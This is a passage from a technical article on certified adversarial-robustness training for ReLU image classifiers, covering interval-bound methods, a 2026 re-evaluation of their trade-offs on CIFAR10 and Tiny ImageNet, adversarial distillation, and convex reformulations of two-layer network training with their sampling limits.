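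The table alone can't separate these effects. A better test widened the intervals artificially. One version added a constant to each end before every ReLU, and the others added an amount that jumped between zero and that constant as the interval moved. These other versions are strictly tighter but discontinuous. With the constant set to 1, certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0% for the continuous version, 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with the most jumps, over four runs each. The benefit of extra tightness outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but not from many. With a constant of 0.01, all versions reached between 85% and 87%.

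Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the relaxations, but removing one bad property usually made another property worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts their explanation and proposes smoothing the loss instead of changing the relaxation.

### Certified results in 2026

The leading methods for ReLU networks now combine interval bounds with adversarial attacks. SABR finds a strong perturbation with PGD and propagates intervals only from a small box around it. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the loss under PGD and the interval bound on the loss. Neither objective is guaranteed to be an upper bound on φ, so these methods solve a different problem, chosen because it tends to produce networks that are both accurate and easy to verify.

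A separate program checks the trained network and produces the certificate. It splits the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active and bounds each case with a relaxation. Exact verification is NP-complete and the number of cases can grow exponentially, so evaluators set a time limit for each input.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same search procedure and 300 trials per method on each benchmark. They looked for the best trade-offs between certified and clean accuracy, requiring a minimum level of each.

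| Data set | ℓ∞ radius | Minimum certified accuracy | Minimum clean accuracy | Result compared with earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 2/255 | 40% | 60% | SABR improved both by more than 1% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 25% | 40% | Similar certified accuracy, higher clean accuracy |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 15% | 20% | MTL-IBP improved both by about 2% |

The minimums are search thresholds, not the best results, but they show how far certified training is from solving these tasks. At 8/255, a network could meet the minimum with robustness proofs for only a quarter of the test images. All four methods, including plain IBP from 2018, contributed to the best trade-offs at that radius, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled.

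Even the improvements are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is common in the field. When they instead tuned on a held-out 20% of the training images, every method's trade-offs on CIFAR10 were worse, though part of this drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train a certified network (the student) to imitate an adversarially trained one (the teacher). They minimise a weighted sum of the interval bound and a distillation term, which compares the student's output on an attacked image with the teacher's output on the clean image. The distillation term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels, so it is not a lower bound on φ either. They report the highest certified accuracy on several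 benchmarks for ReLU networks, and up to 5.40 percentage points more than when the student imitates the teacher's internal features.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also reports gains from imitation but leaves out CIFAR10 at 8/255. According to the paper, the unquestioned leaders on that benchmark are Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast the network's output can change.

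### Two-layer networks as convex programs

All of these training objectives are still non-convex in θ. Pilanci and Ergen (2020) showed that ordinary training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer is equivalent to a convex program. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) extended this method to adversarial training.

The construction relies on activation patterns. The pattern of a hidden unit with weights u is the set of training inputs xᵢ that activate it, meaning those with u·xᵢ ≥ 0. For all u with the same pattern, the unit's output on the training data is linear in u. These u also form a convex cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number leaves the pattern unchanged.

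1. List all the patterns that occur for some u. For each pattern j, introduce a vector vⱼ for units with positive output weights and a vector wⱼ for units with negative ones.
2. Constrain vⱼ and wⱼ to the cone of pattern j. The network's output on xᵢ is then xᵢ·gᵢ, where gᵢ is the sum of vⱼ − wⱼ over the patterns that are on at xᵢ. This is linear in the new variables.
3. Ordinary training penalises each unit by (β/2)(‖u‖₂² + a²), where a is its output weight and β > 0. For a given product v = |a|u, the smallest possible penalty is β‖v‖₂, so the convex program uses β‖vⱼ‖₂ and β‖wⱼ‖₂.
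4. Solve the program, then turn each nonzero vⱼ back into a unit with weights vⱼ/√‖vⱼ‖₂ and output weight √‖vⱼ‖₂. Do the same for wⱼ with a negative output weight.

Without perturbations, the program has the same minimum as the original training problem if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 hidden units always suffice.

In adversarial training, a perturbation might switch a unit on or off, and the formula in step 2 would then be wrong. Bai and colleagues prevent this by strengthening the constraints. If pattern j is on at xᵢ, they require xᵢ·vⱼ ≥ r‖vⱼ‖₁, and if it is off, −xᵢ·vⱼ ≥ r‖vⱼ‖₁, with the same constraints on wⱼ. No unit can then switch anywhere in the ball around a training input. The network is linear in each perturbation, and the worst perturbation has the same closed form as for a linear classifier. With the hinge loss, the program minimises

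(1/n) · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ xᵢ·gᵢ + r‖gᵢ‖₁) + β Σⱼ (‖vⱼ‖₂ + ‖wⱼ‖₂),

which is convex.

This program minimizes the exact worst-case loss over only some networks, so its minimum is an upper bound on the minimum of the original adversarial problem. The two minima are guaranteed to agree only when r = 0. The restriction on networks can be severe. For example, if a training input is at x = 0, the constraints exclude relu(x) + relu(−x) for every positive r, because both units switch at 0.

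### The number of patterns and the cost of sampling

Each training input defines a hyperplane through the origin in the space of u, on one side of which the unit is on. The patterns correspond to the regions between these hyperplanes. For n inputs in general position in d dimensions, the number of regions is

2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is polynomial in n for fixed d but grows exponentially when d and n grow together. With 600 inputs in 147 dimensions it exceeds 10¹⁴³, so the full program is hopeless for images.

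Bai and colleagues therefore draw weight vectors at random and keep only the patterns these vectors produce. For the adversarial program they also collect patterns from randomly perturbed inputs. Any of these patterns that don't occur on the clean data add nothing, because the stronger constraints force their vⱼ and wⱼ to zero.

Sampling doesn't guarantee a global minimum of the full program. Bai and colleagues prove that if at least (n + 1)/(ab) − 1 patterns are sampled, then with probability at least 1 − a, one more random pattern would lower the minimum with probability at most b. They infer that the network is nearly optimal, but the theorem doesn't bound how much a missing pattern could lower the loss, and a useful pattern may be very unlikely to be drawn.

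They tested sampling without an adversary on 40 random points in two dimensions and found that the loss stopped improving noticeably at 128 sampled patterns. They compared this with an upper bound of 11,239 on the number of patterns. However, 40 lines through the origin divide a plane into only 80 regions, so a sample of 128 can already include every pattern.

The adversarial experiment used 600 CIFAR10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 values each, with 36 sampled patterns and r = 10. The sampling theorem gives no guarantee at this size, because even the better of its two formulas requires about 12,000 patterns for a = b = 0.1. Convex training was nevertheless more accurate than FGSM and PGD training on both clean and attacked images. Its training objective was also lower, even though it is an upper bound, so gradient descent had clearly missed good networks. Wong and Kolter's method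 was also less accurate than convex training, at 74.05% on clean images and 58.65% under PGD. The networks had at most 72 hidden units, and the experiment tested robustness with attacks without certifying it for the test images.

Larger problems take much longer to solve, and a lower training loss does not always help. Bai and colleagues trained networks without an adversary on 11,809 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8, using 24 sampled patterns and the squared loss. They compared a general-purpose convex solver with ten iterations of ADMM, which splits the program into smaller pieces.

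| Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the network | 422.4 | 98.86% | 74 seconds |
| ADMM, 10 iterations | 223.2 | 98.90% | 802 seconds |
| General-purpose convex solver | 1.146 | 70.99% | 14,879 seconds |

The solver came closest to the global minimum and produced by far the worst classifier, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting.
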